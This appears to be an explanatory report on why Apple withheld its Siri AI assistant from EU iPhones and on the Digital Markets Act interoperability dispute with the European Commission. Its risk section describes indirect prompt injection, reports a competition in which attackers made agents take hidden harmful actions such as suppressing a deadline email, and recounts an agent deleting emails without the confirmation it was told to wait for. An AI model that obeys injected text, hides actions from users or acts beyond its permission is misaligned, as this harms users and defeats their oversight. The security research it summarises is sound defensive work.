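On the same page, the Commission describes an earlier dispute that helps its case. In February 2024, Apple announced it would remove web apps from the iPhone's home screen in the EU. Apple said supporting them with other companies' browser engines raised complex security and privacy concerns and would need an architecture that iOS did not have. About two weeks later, after talks with the Commission, Apple reversed its decision. The Commission maintains that the DMA neither required nor justified the removal.

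Apple has blamed the DMA and security for a missing feature before, and later kept the feature. That is a reason to examine its current claim closely, but it doesn't prove the claim wrong, because keeping an existing feature is much easier than building safe access for assistants that can read messages and act inside apps.

### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) of the DMA (European Union, 2022) requires a gatekeeper to give other providers of services and hardware "effective interoperability" with the same hardware and software features that its own products can use through the operating system. The gatekeeper may not charge for this.

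Other companies, such as smartwatch makers and AI assistant developers, benefit directly. iPhone owners benefit indirectly because they can choose from more products that work well with their phones.

Article 6(7) also applies to designated virtual assistants, but the Commission hasn't designated Siri. Apple's designated services are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS, so its duty here comes from the two operating systems. Apple must share the system features that Siri AI uses, but not Siri AI itself or its models. If Siri AI can search a person's messages through iOS, a rival assistant must be able to do the same. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) describes Apple as having to open Siri AI itself to rival assistants, which blurs this distinction.

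For companies that compete with services a gatekeeper supplies alongside its platform, the duty applies whether or not the features are part of the operating system. The boundary between the assistant and the system isn't always obvious, and Apple might argue that the semantic index of a user's data is part of Siri AI and not a feature of iOS. Under this rule, that argument probably wouldn't help Apple much.

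The integrity clause of Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper such as Apple take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the operating system or the features involved, but the gatekeeper has to justify them. If Apple wants to place its own software between a rival assistant and the user's data, it has to explain why something less restrictive, such as a permission prompt, would not be enough.

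The clause's wording supports one argument Apple could make, that lawmakers left it too little room to protect people's messages and photos. The clause protects integrity but doesn't mention privacy, whereas the equivalent clause for messaging services, in Article 7, covers "integrity, security and privacy".

Article 8 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply in ways that also respect EU data protection and cybersecurity law, so the DMA doesn't authorise Apple to give rivals access that breaks those laws. This weakens Apple's claim that it would have to open up private data without essential protections. It is less clear how much protection Apple may add beyond what those laws require.

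Under Article 13, where data protection law requires a user's consent, a gatekeeper must either let the other company ask for it directly or find another lawful way to comply. It may not make consent harder for a rival to obtain than for its own service.

### The March 2025 decisions

The DMA doesn't define effective interoperability in detail. The Commission set out what it means for some iPhone features on 19 March 2025, when it adopted two decisions about Apple.

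The first decision covers nine features that connect iPhones to other devices. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), only an Apple Watch could receive iPhone notifications with images and offer ways to reply to them. The Commission told Apple to offer the same functions to other companies' watches. It also told Apple to let other companies' devices use automatic pairing with nearby devices, headphone switching between devices, and the features behind AirDrop file transfers and AirPlay media casting.

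Other companies' access to all nine features must be "equally effective" to Apple's own. Apple may not impose more cumbersome settings or extra friction on users. When its own products gain a new function in one of these features, it must make that function available to other companies too.

Apple can put controls on the equal access it must provide. For example, it has to share the iPhone's saved Wi-Fi networks, including passwords, with other companies' devices, but it can apply the same user controls and permissions that it applies to its own devices.

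If the Commission took the same approach to assistants, Apple could ask users for permission before a rival reads their messages, as long as Siri AI had to ask as well. If an extra warning appeared only for rivals, Apple would have to justify it under the integrity clause. This is an inference, because the nine features do not include searching messages or controlling apps. The decision shows how the Commission interprets Article 6(7) but contains no specific rules for Siri AI.

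The second decision is about how developers ask Apple for access to features of iOS and iPadOS. It requires better technical documentation, predictable timelines, a way to resolve disputes and public tracking of requests. A developer in the EU who wants the same access as Siri AI would use this process, which includes the form that an Apple engineer recommended on the company's forum.

Apple asked the Commission to waive five of the nine obligations in the first decision. The Commission refused on 4 August 2025 and published its refusal on 19 September, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects Apple’s requests for annulment of interoperability decisions*. The Commission said it could grant a waiver only in exceptional circumstances and that Apple was merely trying to have most of the original decision withdrawn, MLex's *Apple sees EU Commission reject waiver request* (2025)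 reported.

The Financial Times reports that Apple first proposed its intermediary for assistants about three months after that refusal. Apple therefore had good reason to expect the Commission to reject any plan that looked like another waiver.

### Apple's challenge in court

Apple is also challenging the interoperability duty in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. It has lost one case there, but the court has not yet decided whether Article 6(7) itself is lawful.

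In the first case, which began in November 2023, Apple asked the General Court to annul the designation of iOS to the extent that it required Apple to comply with Article 6(7). At an October 2025 hearing, Apple's lawyer Daniel Beard said the DMA "imposes hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Attacks EU Crackdown in Digital Law’s Biggest Court Test* (2025).

The General Court dismissed Apple's actions on 8 July 2026. It confirmed that Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store, but ruled that Apple could not challenge the interoperability duty in a case about its designation. *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (CJEU, 2026) explains that Article 6(7), which imposes the duty, was not the legal basis for the designation and had no direct legal connection with it.

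FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) presents the judgment as the failure of Apple's attack on interoperability. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) is a campaign group that took part in the case on the Commission's side. It correctly says that Apple's duties remain in force, but acknowledges that the court did not rule on the substance of Article 6(7).

Apple has separately challenged both March 2025 decisions. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). In the case about the request process, the Commission replies that it had to step in because Apple took no "proactive steps" to open its system and only responds to requests. It also says none of its measures would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code, according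 to Tech Policy Press' *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple*.

FSFE's *DMA* page, which records the July judgment, lists that case as ongoing. TechCentral.ie also reported after the judgment that the court was still due to rule on interoperability.

None of these cases concerns Siri AI directly, but a victory for Apple could change the dispute, especially if the court found that the Commission had demanded more than Article 6(7) allows. In the meantime, Apple has to comply, and the Commission can fairly say it is enforcing a law that no court has overturned.

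### Exemptions and formal guidance

The text of the DMA supports the Commission's claim that it couldn't grant a general exemption for Siri AI. The Commission can lift a duty such as Article 6(7) on only two grounds. It can suspend the duty if exceptional circumstances beyond a company's control mean that compliance would endanger the economic viability of the company's business in the EU, and it can exempt a company for reasons of public health or public security. Needing more time to build a safe system doesn't obviously fit either ground, and Apple didn't mention applying under either in its June statement.

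The law offers a formal way to settle what a company must do, called "specification proceedings", in which the Commission works out concrete measures with the gatekeeper. The March 2025 decisions came from these proceedings. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings within three months and invite comments from others. In the connected-devices case, it received 63 responses to its consultation. It then adopts a binding decision within six months of the start of proceedings.

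In a specification decision, the Commission neither accuses the company of breaking the law nor fines it. Fines come with a non-compliance decision and can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. Apple would risk such a decision if it launched Siri AI on EU iPhones without opening access to rivals. Holding the assistant back doesn't break the law, since the Commission says that gatekeepers alone decide which products to launch.

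The Commission had not opened specification proceedings for Siri AI by late August 2026. Its question-and-answer page at the time listed two sets of proceedings on AI, both about Google. Apple's October statement about working constructively with the EU did not mention any proceedings for Siri AI.

Either side could have tried to start the process. Article 8(3) lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to assess measures that it "intends to implement", so Apple didn't have to build its Trusted System Agent before making a formal request. Apple would have had to submit a reasoned explanation of the design, with a version the Commission could share with other companies. Apple has not said that it made a request.

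The Commission doesn't have to accept a formal request. By Gruber's account, it told Apple in talks to build the system first and then wait for a verdict. If so, it demanded more in those talks than the law requires for a formal request. It could also have opened proceedings on its own initiative, as it did for Google in January 2026.

Formal proceedings might also have addressed Apple's wish for more time. The March 2025 decision sets deadlines for Apple's measures, and Google has until 2027 to carry out the Commission's measures for AI assistants on Android, according to Wolters Kluwer. Such deadlines give a company time to build what the law requires without exempting it. The Commission evidently accepts gradual compliance when it has set the timetable itself and has heard from competitors, but it rejected Apple's timetable, which would have begun with the launch of Apple's own assistant.

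### How the two accounts of the talks compare

Apple says it offered a safe solution and the Commission turned it down, while the Commission says Apple asked to be excused from the law. Much of both accounts can be true at once, although MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) presents them as two different stories.

| Question | Apple's account | The Commission's account | Can both be true? |
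|---|---|---|---|
| Why is Siri AI missing from EU iPhones? | The DMA prevents Apple from shipping it | Nothing in the DMA prohibits it, and Apple decided not to launch | Yes, if the obstacle is a condition that Apple would not or could not meet |
| What did Apple ask for? | To launch Siri AI and phase in its solution for rivals over 18 months | An exemption of at least 18 months | Yes, these are probably the same plan |
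| Did Apple propose a solution? | Yes, the Trusted System Agent | It made no concrete proposal that would comply | Yes, if the proposal was too vague or did not comply |
| Did Apple try to find a solution? | Yes, over several months | No, it simply asked for an exemption | No |
| What access must rivals get? | Nearly unlimited access, without essential protections | Equivalent features, subject to user consent | No |
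| Who held up the talks? | Regulators refused to engage constructively | Apple asked for an exemption instead of looking for a solution | No, though this is partly a matter of judgement |

On the first question, the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. Lefebvre points out that Apple's reasoning starts from a real obligation to give rival assistants capabilities equivalent to Siri's. The Commission is right that Apple made the decision, but Apple made it because of a legal condition it doesn't face in most other countries, so the DMA is still part of the explanation.

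The 18-month period is the clearest example of Apple and the Commission describing the same proposal differently. Pixel Envy identifies Apple's phased rollout as the exemption Regnier was talking about. Apple could honestly call this the gradual introduction of a safeguard, and the Commission could just as honestly call it 18 months in which Apple would not fully comply with Article 6(7). The one difference is that Apple gives 18 months as the length of the rollout, while the Commission treats it as a minimum.

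The Commission's statements about Apple's efforts are not fully consistent. Regnier said Apple had asked for an exemption "instead of trying" to find a suitable solution, but he also said Apple had been unable to develop one that met EU standards, which suggests that it did try. The Commission told Neowin, and Cardoso told Hart, that Apple had proposed no compliant solution. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission says only that Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply, apart from the exemption. This last version is the most cautious and the easiest to reconcile with Apple's account, since Apple may have made a proposal that was too general or that the Commission considered unlawful.

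The disagreement about access is harder to resolve. Apple says regulators want AI systems to be able to act without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". The Commission says access would depend on the user's consent. The text of the law favours the Commission on the basic point of consent, because other EU laws on data protection and security continue to apply.

But consent does not guarantee ongoing control. A user might agree once to let an assistant read and send messages, and not know what it does with them a week later. The Commission has not said publicly which ongoing controls it would accept on the iPhone, so Apple's objection could still hold even if every rival had to ask for permission first.

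Apple's accusation that regulators refused to engage became harder to sustain after 30 June, when Tim Cook and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a "constructive" video call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Siri AI was still blocked on EU iPhones afterwards. The call is little evidence of how either side behaved during the earlier, private talks.

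Both sides agree that in June 2026 Apple had no finished system that would give rivals safe and equal access. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI while its competitors waited for that system, but the Commission's position is that Apple has to wait to launch too.

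## The critics' case: Apple is holding Siri AI back by choice

The Commission says that Apple alone decided to withhold Siri AI. Apple's critics agree, and they also offer explanations of why it did so. Three of these are easy to run together:

- The pressure claim is that Apple uses Siri AI's absence to turn its customers against the DMA. Writers at Notebookcheck, ifun.de and Bloomberg have each made a version of it.
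- The unfinished-product claim is that Siri AI wasn't ready, so the dispute cost Apple little. The German technology site mobiFlip makes this claim.
- The reduced-version claim is that Apple could have launched Siri AI in the EU without the features that cause the legal trouble. mobiFlip makes this one too.

mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a comment piece by Oliver Schwuchow from 2 November, combines all three in a few sentences. Schwuchow calls the EU a pretext, says Apple could have left out some extras, and suspects that Apple cast the EU as the villain because Siri AI wasn't finished. But each claim needs its own evidence. Apple could have wanted to put pressure on Brussels even with a finished product, for example.

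### The pressure claim

The claim that Apple is holding Siri AI back by choice appeared within a day of Apple's announcement. Brecher (2026), in *Apple uses Siri AI as anti-EU propaganda, wants to force DMA exemption*, accused Apple of inciting customers against EU policy instead of developing a compliant solution, "probably in the hope of influencing EU antitrust law". Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, wrote only that European users' frustration was probably not unwelcome to Apple. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights told Hart that the delay was "very much a lobbying tactic", and Tsai reached a similar view in July.

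None of these critics cites anyone inside Apple, and they infer the motive mostly from how Apple presented the delay. Nicolas points out that long stretches of the June statement don't read like a factual account of technical or legal obstacles, and that Apple casts itself as the constructive problem-solver.

Apple's own record is better evidence, because it shows that Apple wanted to get rid of the DMA before it announced Siri AI. On 24 September 2025, more than eight months before the announcement, Apple (2025) told the Commission that the law "should be repealed" and replaced. If the law stayed, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce it instead of the Commission. That month Apple also made its case to the public in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), which blamed the law for "concerning changes" to Apple's products.

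Customers did put pressure on the Commission. Officials received hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of depriving Europeans of a new technology, according to the Financial Times article that Gruber quotes. One official said a spokesperson had also received abusive messages, including several death threats.

This evidence shows that Apple benefited politically from the delay and presented it in a way that encouraged complaints, but not that Apple withheld Siri AI to cause them. Apple had asked to launch the assistant in the EU and phase in rivals' access later, so it preferred to launch on its own terms. It may have started using the absence as leverage only after the Commission refused.

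Greg Joswiak said the delay was not "punitive", but even if Apple did not want to punish the EU, it could still hope that customers' complaints would change the law.

### Bloomberg's report on Apple's motives

The pressure claim gained weight when Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's main Apple reporter, made it in his *Power On* newsletter of 4 October. Other sites soon repeated it. MacRumors' *EU iPhone and iPad Users Could Still Face Months-Long Wait* (2026) led with Gurman's forecast that the wait would last about five more months at best. According to Geoffre-Rouland's *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027* (2026), in Tom's Guide France, Apple was counting on its customers' exasperation to turn public opinion against the regulator, but the strategy was slow to work.

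van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, explains how firm this is. He says the motive is Gurman's own assessment and not a strategy that Apple has confirmed. Neither he nor Geoffre-Rouland mentions a source inside Apple for it, named or unnamed. Gurman knows the company well, so his opinion is worth something, but it is not a leak about what Apple's executives decided.

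The claim also became stronger as it spread. Van Genabith's article has a headline accusing Apple of blackmailing the EU, but in the text he writes only that Gurman suspects a strategic reason. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have mistaken an opinion for an established fact.

According to van Genabith, Gurman compares the delay to Apple Intelligence's, which also reached the EU late. Critics made the same accusation then, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief at the time, called Apple's approach "another way of disabling competition", Fortune (2024) reported. But the comparison supports Apple's account about as well as Gurman's. Apple brought those features to EU iPhones in April 2025 after months of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The DMA was still in force, so if Apple had been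 withholding the features until the law was repealed, it abandoned that plan.

### The unfinished-product claim

Schwuchow points out that Apple still labels Siri AI a beta and that the assistant doesn't support several languages, including German. From this he conjectures that Apple always meant to bring Siri AI to the EU once it had a final version, and that the argument with Brussels was partly a distraction until then.

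There is good evidence that the assistant was late. Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported in February that Apple had planned to include the new abilities in iOS 26.4 in March. It said that after problems in testing, Apple was working to spread them over later versions, and some might slip to iOS 27 in September. In March, Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that Apple had again postponed a home display because the new Siri wasn't ready. Apple had first scheduled the display, probably the device it now sells as HomeView, for spring 2025. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but Apple's launch in September fits them.

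However, if Siri AI were late because it was unfinished, it would be late everywhere. Apple released the beta in September to iPhone owners in the United States, the UK and Switzerland. It also released the beta to Mac owners in the EU.

Ireland is the clearest test because most people there speak English. Since 14 September, someone in Dublin has been able to use Siri AI in English on a Mac but not on an iPhone, while someone in London can use it on both. The language and beta label are the same, so the difference between the two iPhones is the region.

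By late October, Siri AI was also evidently ready enough for Apple to release it in French in Paris, though not on phones.

Apple's request to launch in the EU also counts against the claim. A company using the law to hide an unfinished product would have had little reason to ask, unless it was sure of being refused.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Most people in Germany, Austria, Italy and the Netherlands would have had to use Siri AI in a foreign language, so Apple probably lost less by leaving their iPhones out, which could have made it less willing to compromise. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Ireland, and since late October it hasn't applied to France, Spain or Portugal either. The dispute also hurts Apple by preventing it from selling HomeView in the EU.

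### The reduced-version claim

Schwuchow says Apple had several ways to offer Siri AI in the EU, if necessary without some extras, as Google does with its assistant, Gemini. He doesn't say which extras Apple should have dropped.

Apple already offers different AI features in different regions, and it keeps an older version of Writing Tools for people without Siri AI. So it could probably have separated some of Siri AI's abilities from the rest.

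The legal question is whether Apple would still have to open the iPhone to rivals if Siri AI had fewer features. The duty covers the system features that Apple's own services use, so removing a feature from Siri AI should remove the reason to share it, but the duty would still apply to the features that remained. The table applies this reasoning to increasingly capable versions of the assistant. The Commission has not ruled on any of them.

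| What Siri AI would be able to do | What EU users would gain | What rivals could probably demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hold conversations and answer general questions from the web | A chatbot much like those they can already install | Very little, since rival chatbots already do this on the iPhone |
| Also see what is on the screen | Help with a message or web page they have open | Equivalent access to the screen |
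| Also search messages, emails and photos | Personal answers, such as a booking number from an old email | Equivalent access to that data |
| Also act inside apps | The full assistant | Equivalent control of apps |

The critics are therefore right that Apple could have offered a version limited to conversation and web answers, which would have raised few of the problems Apple describes. But that version would have lacked most of what distinguishes Siri AI from an ordinary chatbot app, and Apple would have faced the same dispute with the Commission as soon as it restored the personal features.

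Apple hasn't said whether it considered a reduced version. Nicolas exaggerates when he says Apple presented complete withdrawal as the only option instead of looking for a step-by-step solution. Apple did propose steps, but for its rivals' access, not for Siri AI itself.

Brecher thought in June that a compliant solution was clearly already in development, because a screenshot showed that the Siri app could connect to other companies' chatbots. This is weak evidence, since passing a question to another chatbot is very different from letting that chatbot search the user's messages or control apps. Apple also said that week that none of its engineers were doing such work.

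### What Google's example shows

Google offers Gemini in the EU but is still subject to the interoperability duty, so it is a less helpful precedent than Schwuchow suggests. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the Commission's proceedings on Android are the first to apply the duty to AI services. According to Wolters Kluwer, the final decision covers twelve of the thirteen features the Commission originally considered.

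Google has also held some features back. Jack Wellborn, a technology writer whom Tsai quotes, says Google's new AI features are either under Commission scrutiny or withheld from the EU to avoid that scrutiny. If so, Google faces much the same choice as Apple and has decided separately for each feature.

Google's case helps the critics in one respect, because it shows that a company can keep an assistant on the EU market while it works out how to open its system. But Apple would be launching a new assistant after the Commission had refused it extra time, which would carry a greater risk of a fine.

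Apple has also rejected the terms the Commission was drawing up for Google. In its response to the draft measures, Apple acknowledged that they applied only to Android, but said that imposing them on iOS would be "fundamentally incompatible" with how it designs products. Apple therefore objects to the terms themselves, not only to the time it has to meet them. Gruber doesn't expect Apple ever to agree to such a system. He says, for example, that Apple wouldn't let rival assistants run in the background without restrictions.

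### The writers who blame the law

Some writers put the blame mainly on the EU. MacDailyNews' *EU bureaucrats’ red tape blocks Apple’s advanced Siri AI for Europeans* (2026) treats the delay as excessive regulation holding back technology. Gruber argues more fully that the policy is "indefensible on practical grounds" and doesn't benefit Europeans, and he thinks the complaints to the Commission are what one would expect from an unpopular policy. He also sees no contradiction between Apple's position and the Commission's statement that Apple alone made the decision.

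Gruber also asks why Apple or Google would build a separate system just for the EU. He argues that iPhone owners there are unlikely to switch to Android if Apple doesn't, because Google's assistant has regulatory problems of its own. He overstates those problems when he says the Commission had found Android's AI noncompliant. The proceedings on Google set out what it must do and don't accuse it of breaking the law. But his main point holds, and Apple may be leaving Siri AI out of the EU simply because a special version would cost a lot and bring in little, without any plan to stir up customers.

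The critics have a reasonable answer to the complaint that Apple would have to build such a version without knowing whether the Commission would accept it. Wojtek Pietrusiewicz, also quoted by Tsai, points out that Apple treats app developers the same way, telling them to build an app, submit it and see whether Apple approves it. Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, asked in Hart's article why Apple needed another 18 months. He said the duty was predictable and that Apple should have worked on rivals' access while it was developing Siri AI. His argument is one of the strongest for holding Apple responsible for the delay, because it doesn't depend on guessing Apple's motives.

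Other critics object in principle to Apple deciding whom users can trust. *Siri AI and the EU* (Reece, 2026) compares Apple's policy to making Gmail available to AI only on Android phones. Reece, a developer, wants to choose for himself whether ChatGPT can read his iMessage history.

Wellborn thinks Apple is acting out of "greed and spite", but also that the DMA and its enforcement are unusually difficult and capricious. He says people who see only spite assume there is an obvious way to comply but never describe it. He was writing about iPhone Mirroring, but the same is true of most critics of the Siri AI delay.

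Hart expects Apple to find a way to offer Siri AI in the EU eventually, because the EU is a huge market, and cites the iPhone's switch to USB-C as an example of Apple giving in to EU rules. The comparison is limited, because Apple needed USB-C to keep selling new iPhones in the EU but can sell them there without Siri AI.

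## How risky access for rival assistants would be

Apple could be using the delay as leverage and still be right that rival assistants with Siri AI's access would endanger people's data. The danger is real, but much of it comes with any assistant of this kind, including Siri AI. How much danger rivals would add depends mainly on which companies get access and on what terms.

### What each kind of access exposes

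Users can start Siri AI by voice, and it can read the screen, search personal data and act inside apps. In May, Apple (2026) described the risks of similar access in its reply to the Commission's draft measures for Android. The reply is advocacy, but it cites real incidents.

An assistant that starts by voice has to listen constantly for its wake word. It sometimes mishears and may then record a conversation by accident. Other people can also activate it on purpose. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement included a phrase that activated viewers' Google Home speakers. Apple also objected that the Android draft would let an outside app control when recording stops.

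An assistant that reads a phone's screen can see any bank balance, login code or private message shown there, whether or not its task requires it. Apple gives the example of Vultur, banking malware that recorded victims' screens in real time. An assistant would have that access as part of its normal operation, without the trickery Vultur's makers needed to get it.

Searching personal data gives an assistant access to more information, because it can cover years of messages and photos. Those messages also contain information about friends and relatives who never agreed to share it with the assistant's maker. Even the list of apps on a phone can be distinctive enough to identify its owner, according to research Apple cites.

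A phone normally keeps each app in a sandbox, which stops a compromised app from reaching the others. An assistant that works across apps has to cross those boundaries, and its mistakes can do lasting damage even when no attacker is involved. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting a Meta director's emails, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation.

### How a message can mislead an assistant

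These kinds of access are most dangerous in combination. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) explains that text from an email or web page can reach an AI model in the same stream as the user's instructions. The model may then treat a stranger's words as a command. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain text meant for the assistant rather than the reader. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

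Siri AI can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Sullivan cites, warns about any assistant that can do all three, because an attacker can trick it into handing the private data to a stranger.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often such attacks succeed. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 AI models. The 41 simulated tasks included handling email, shopping and writing software. To succeed, a participant generally had to make the model take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. In one task, the participant had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

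Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures don't measure how often people's assistants go wrong in daily life. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a real attacker can send the same message to thousands of people, so even a very low success rate could produce victims. Siri AI was not in the competition, and the models that were date from 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

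*Not an A11y* (2026) covers a case closer to a phone assistant. It tested MobileRun, an agent that operates an Android phone, with two models that anyone can download. With one model, misleading content in apps and notifications often led the agent to act against the user's wishes. The other model resisted several kinds of attack better. A small developer could build a rival assistant on models like these, so it would matter who got deep access to the iPhone.

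The competition does show, as Apple says, that every model is vulnerable, but Apple gives no reason to think Siri AI is an exception. Attackers also succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so testing could help a regulator or phone maker tell safer assistants from riskier ones.

### Which risks outsiders would add

The table separates the risks of having such an assistant at all from those of letting another company supply it.

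| Access | What could go wrong with any assistant, including Siri AI | What an outside company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Starting by voice | It mishears and records a private conversation | The company keeps the recording |
| Reading the screen | It takes in a login code that the task doesn't require | A dishonest app uses the access to spy |
| Searching personal data | A malicious message tricks it into revealing something | The company builds a profile of the user or loses the data in a breach |
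| Acting inside apps | It misunderstands and deletes or sends the wrong thing | A fake assistant makes payments or changes settings on purpose |

Replacing Siri AI with an equally well-built rival would leave the risks in the middle column about the same. Using both would increase the risks, because attackers would have two assistants to target. A badly built rival would also increase the risks, while one built better than Siri AI could reduce them.

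Apple's strongest argument, in the right-hand column, is that other developers lack a platform owner's incentive to protect the whole device. That is a good reason to be wary of an unknown developer, but it's less convincing for a large AI company that would lose customers if its assistant leaked their messages.

Siri AI's users have to trust a company too. Apple lets outside researchers inspect Private Cloud Compute but has not yet opened its newer cloud arrangement, which involves Google's technology, to the same inspection. Until it does, Sullivan notes, users largely have to take Apple's word that the arrangement is secure.

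### How well the possible safeguards work

The Commission relies partly on consent, but people often agree to more than they should. Apple's reply summarises a survey of 205 people from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu and colleagues, 2025). No participant chose suitable permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much access. When an AI agent wrongly claimed to need certain data, 78.2% of users shared it.

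In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested several ways of handling an AI agent's permissions. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, and another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money or deleting files.

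The standing rules gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead under them, compared with about 40% when people had to approve each action and 46% with the automated reviewer. Most people in the rules group had chosen "ask", then approved the action when prompted. People may be more careful with their own money and messages than in a simulation, but a permission prompt isn't enough by itself to prevent unwanted actions.

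Users asked for consent can't easily judge the company behind an assistant, and vetting would address that. A certifier could reject fake assistants, examine how a company handles data and require tests like those in the competition. But a malicious message could still manipulate a certified assistant. Apple would also be judging its own competitors if it did the vetting, while it argues that if an independent body did it, nobody would be clearly accountable when a harmful app got through.

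Narrower permissions limit the damage when something else fails. A user might let an assistant read the calendar but not messages, or draft an email but not send it. An attacker who misled that assistant would have fewer ways to get private data out. However, an assistant that has to stop before every message is less useful. Siri AI involves the same trade-off. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) writes that Siri AI's greater usefulness requires deeper access, which users can partly restrict.

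Apple's proposed intermediary would build such limits into the operating system. According to the May reply, such an intermediary could restrict what data reaches a rival, hide especially sensitive screens, check proposed actions and ask the user to confirm some of them. This should protect people from a dishonest assistant better than a consent screen would, because the assistant wouldn't get direct access to everything on the phone.

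However, Apple calls the agent "AI-native", which suggests it would use AI to interpret requests. If it also read untrusted messages, an attacker might mislead the agent itself. The agent would also give Apple a great deal of control over how well competitors' assistants worked.

None of the four is enough alone, but they guard against different failures, and a phone maker could combine them. The Commission's decision on Android partly does this.

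### What the Commission decided for Android

In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI services the access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. It published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 because it treats integration with Google's own apps as a separate feature.

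| What rivals can do | Android features covered | Can Google limit access to certified services? |
|---|---|---|
| Start easily | Home-button press, wake word | No |
| Use the live microphone, camera and screen | Ambient data | No |
| Search app data and offer timely suggestions | Central access to app data, context-aware intelligence | Yes |
| Act in apps and change settings | Actions that apps offer, screen automation, system integration | Yes |
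| Use the phone's computing resources | Google's on-device models, rivals' own on-device models, background tasks | No |

Screen automation lets an assistant operate an app by imitating the user, for example to order groceries in the background. The other method is more restricted because the assistant can perform only tasks that the app's developer and the user have made available, such as creating a note.

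Users must be able to consent to each assistant's access. For the five restricted features, Google may also require a service to meet privacy, security and integrity standards. According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions can include protection against the main risks of AI agents and a process for keeping up with new vulnerabilities. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm.

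Google still objects, and Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) set out its case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. The two lead security work on Android, and twelve outside security specialists co-signed their post. Several of these specialists work for firms that test or certify products, so they know the subject, but their firms might gain business from stricter checks.

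Their most serious objection is that Google must open the live microphone, camera and screen to any app, without certification. The Commission replies that outside apps will face the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google does. Google has a point, given how readily people approved unwanted actions in Yan's study. It's hard to see why searching stored data should require certification when continuous access to the microphone doesn't.

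Google also says the decision requires it to let users bypass certification, even for screen automation. The Commission's public summary doesn't mention a bypass. If it works as Google describes, a scammer could talk someone into using it, so vetting would give the least protection to people who are easily scammed.

The complaint about outside certifiers is weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman say an app could gain access through such a certifier without Google's oversight, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certifications. Google wants to use outside expertise but make the final decision on each assistant itself.

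Giving Google that much control would also have a drawback. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group that welcomed the decision, points out that Google and Apple control more than 99% of phones in the EU. It argues that without enforced access, Gemini and Siri would be the only mobile assistants available.

Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. The decision gives Google until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features, and another year to let several assistants respond to their own wake words at the same time. It is therefore too early to know how well the safeguards work in practice.

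### How far the Android case applies to the iPhone

The decision binds only Google, but Apple has the same interoperability duty, and Siri AI's main abilities all have counterparts on the Android list. The decision is therefore the best available guide to what the Commission might accept on the iPhone.

The final decision also weakens part of Apple's case, because it gives the platform owner a larger role than the Android draft did. In a document from May, Apple complained that the draft reduced the safeguards to user consent alone. That was already an exaggeration, because the draft also allowed vetting by independent bodies, which Apple criticised in the same document.

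The Commission seems to have accepted some of the reasoning behind Apple's warnings. In its March 2025 decision on connected devices, it told Apple that distrust of other companies wasn't enough to justify restrictions. But it has taken a softer approach to Android, and Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely reason is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than accessories such as watches and headphones.

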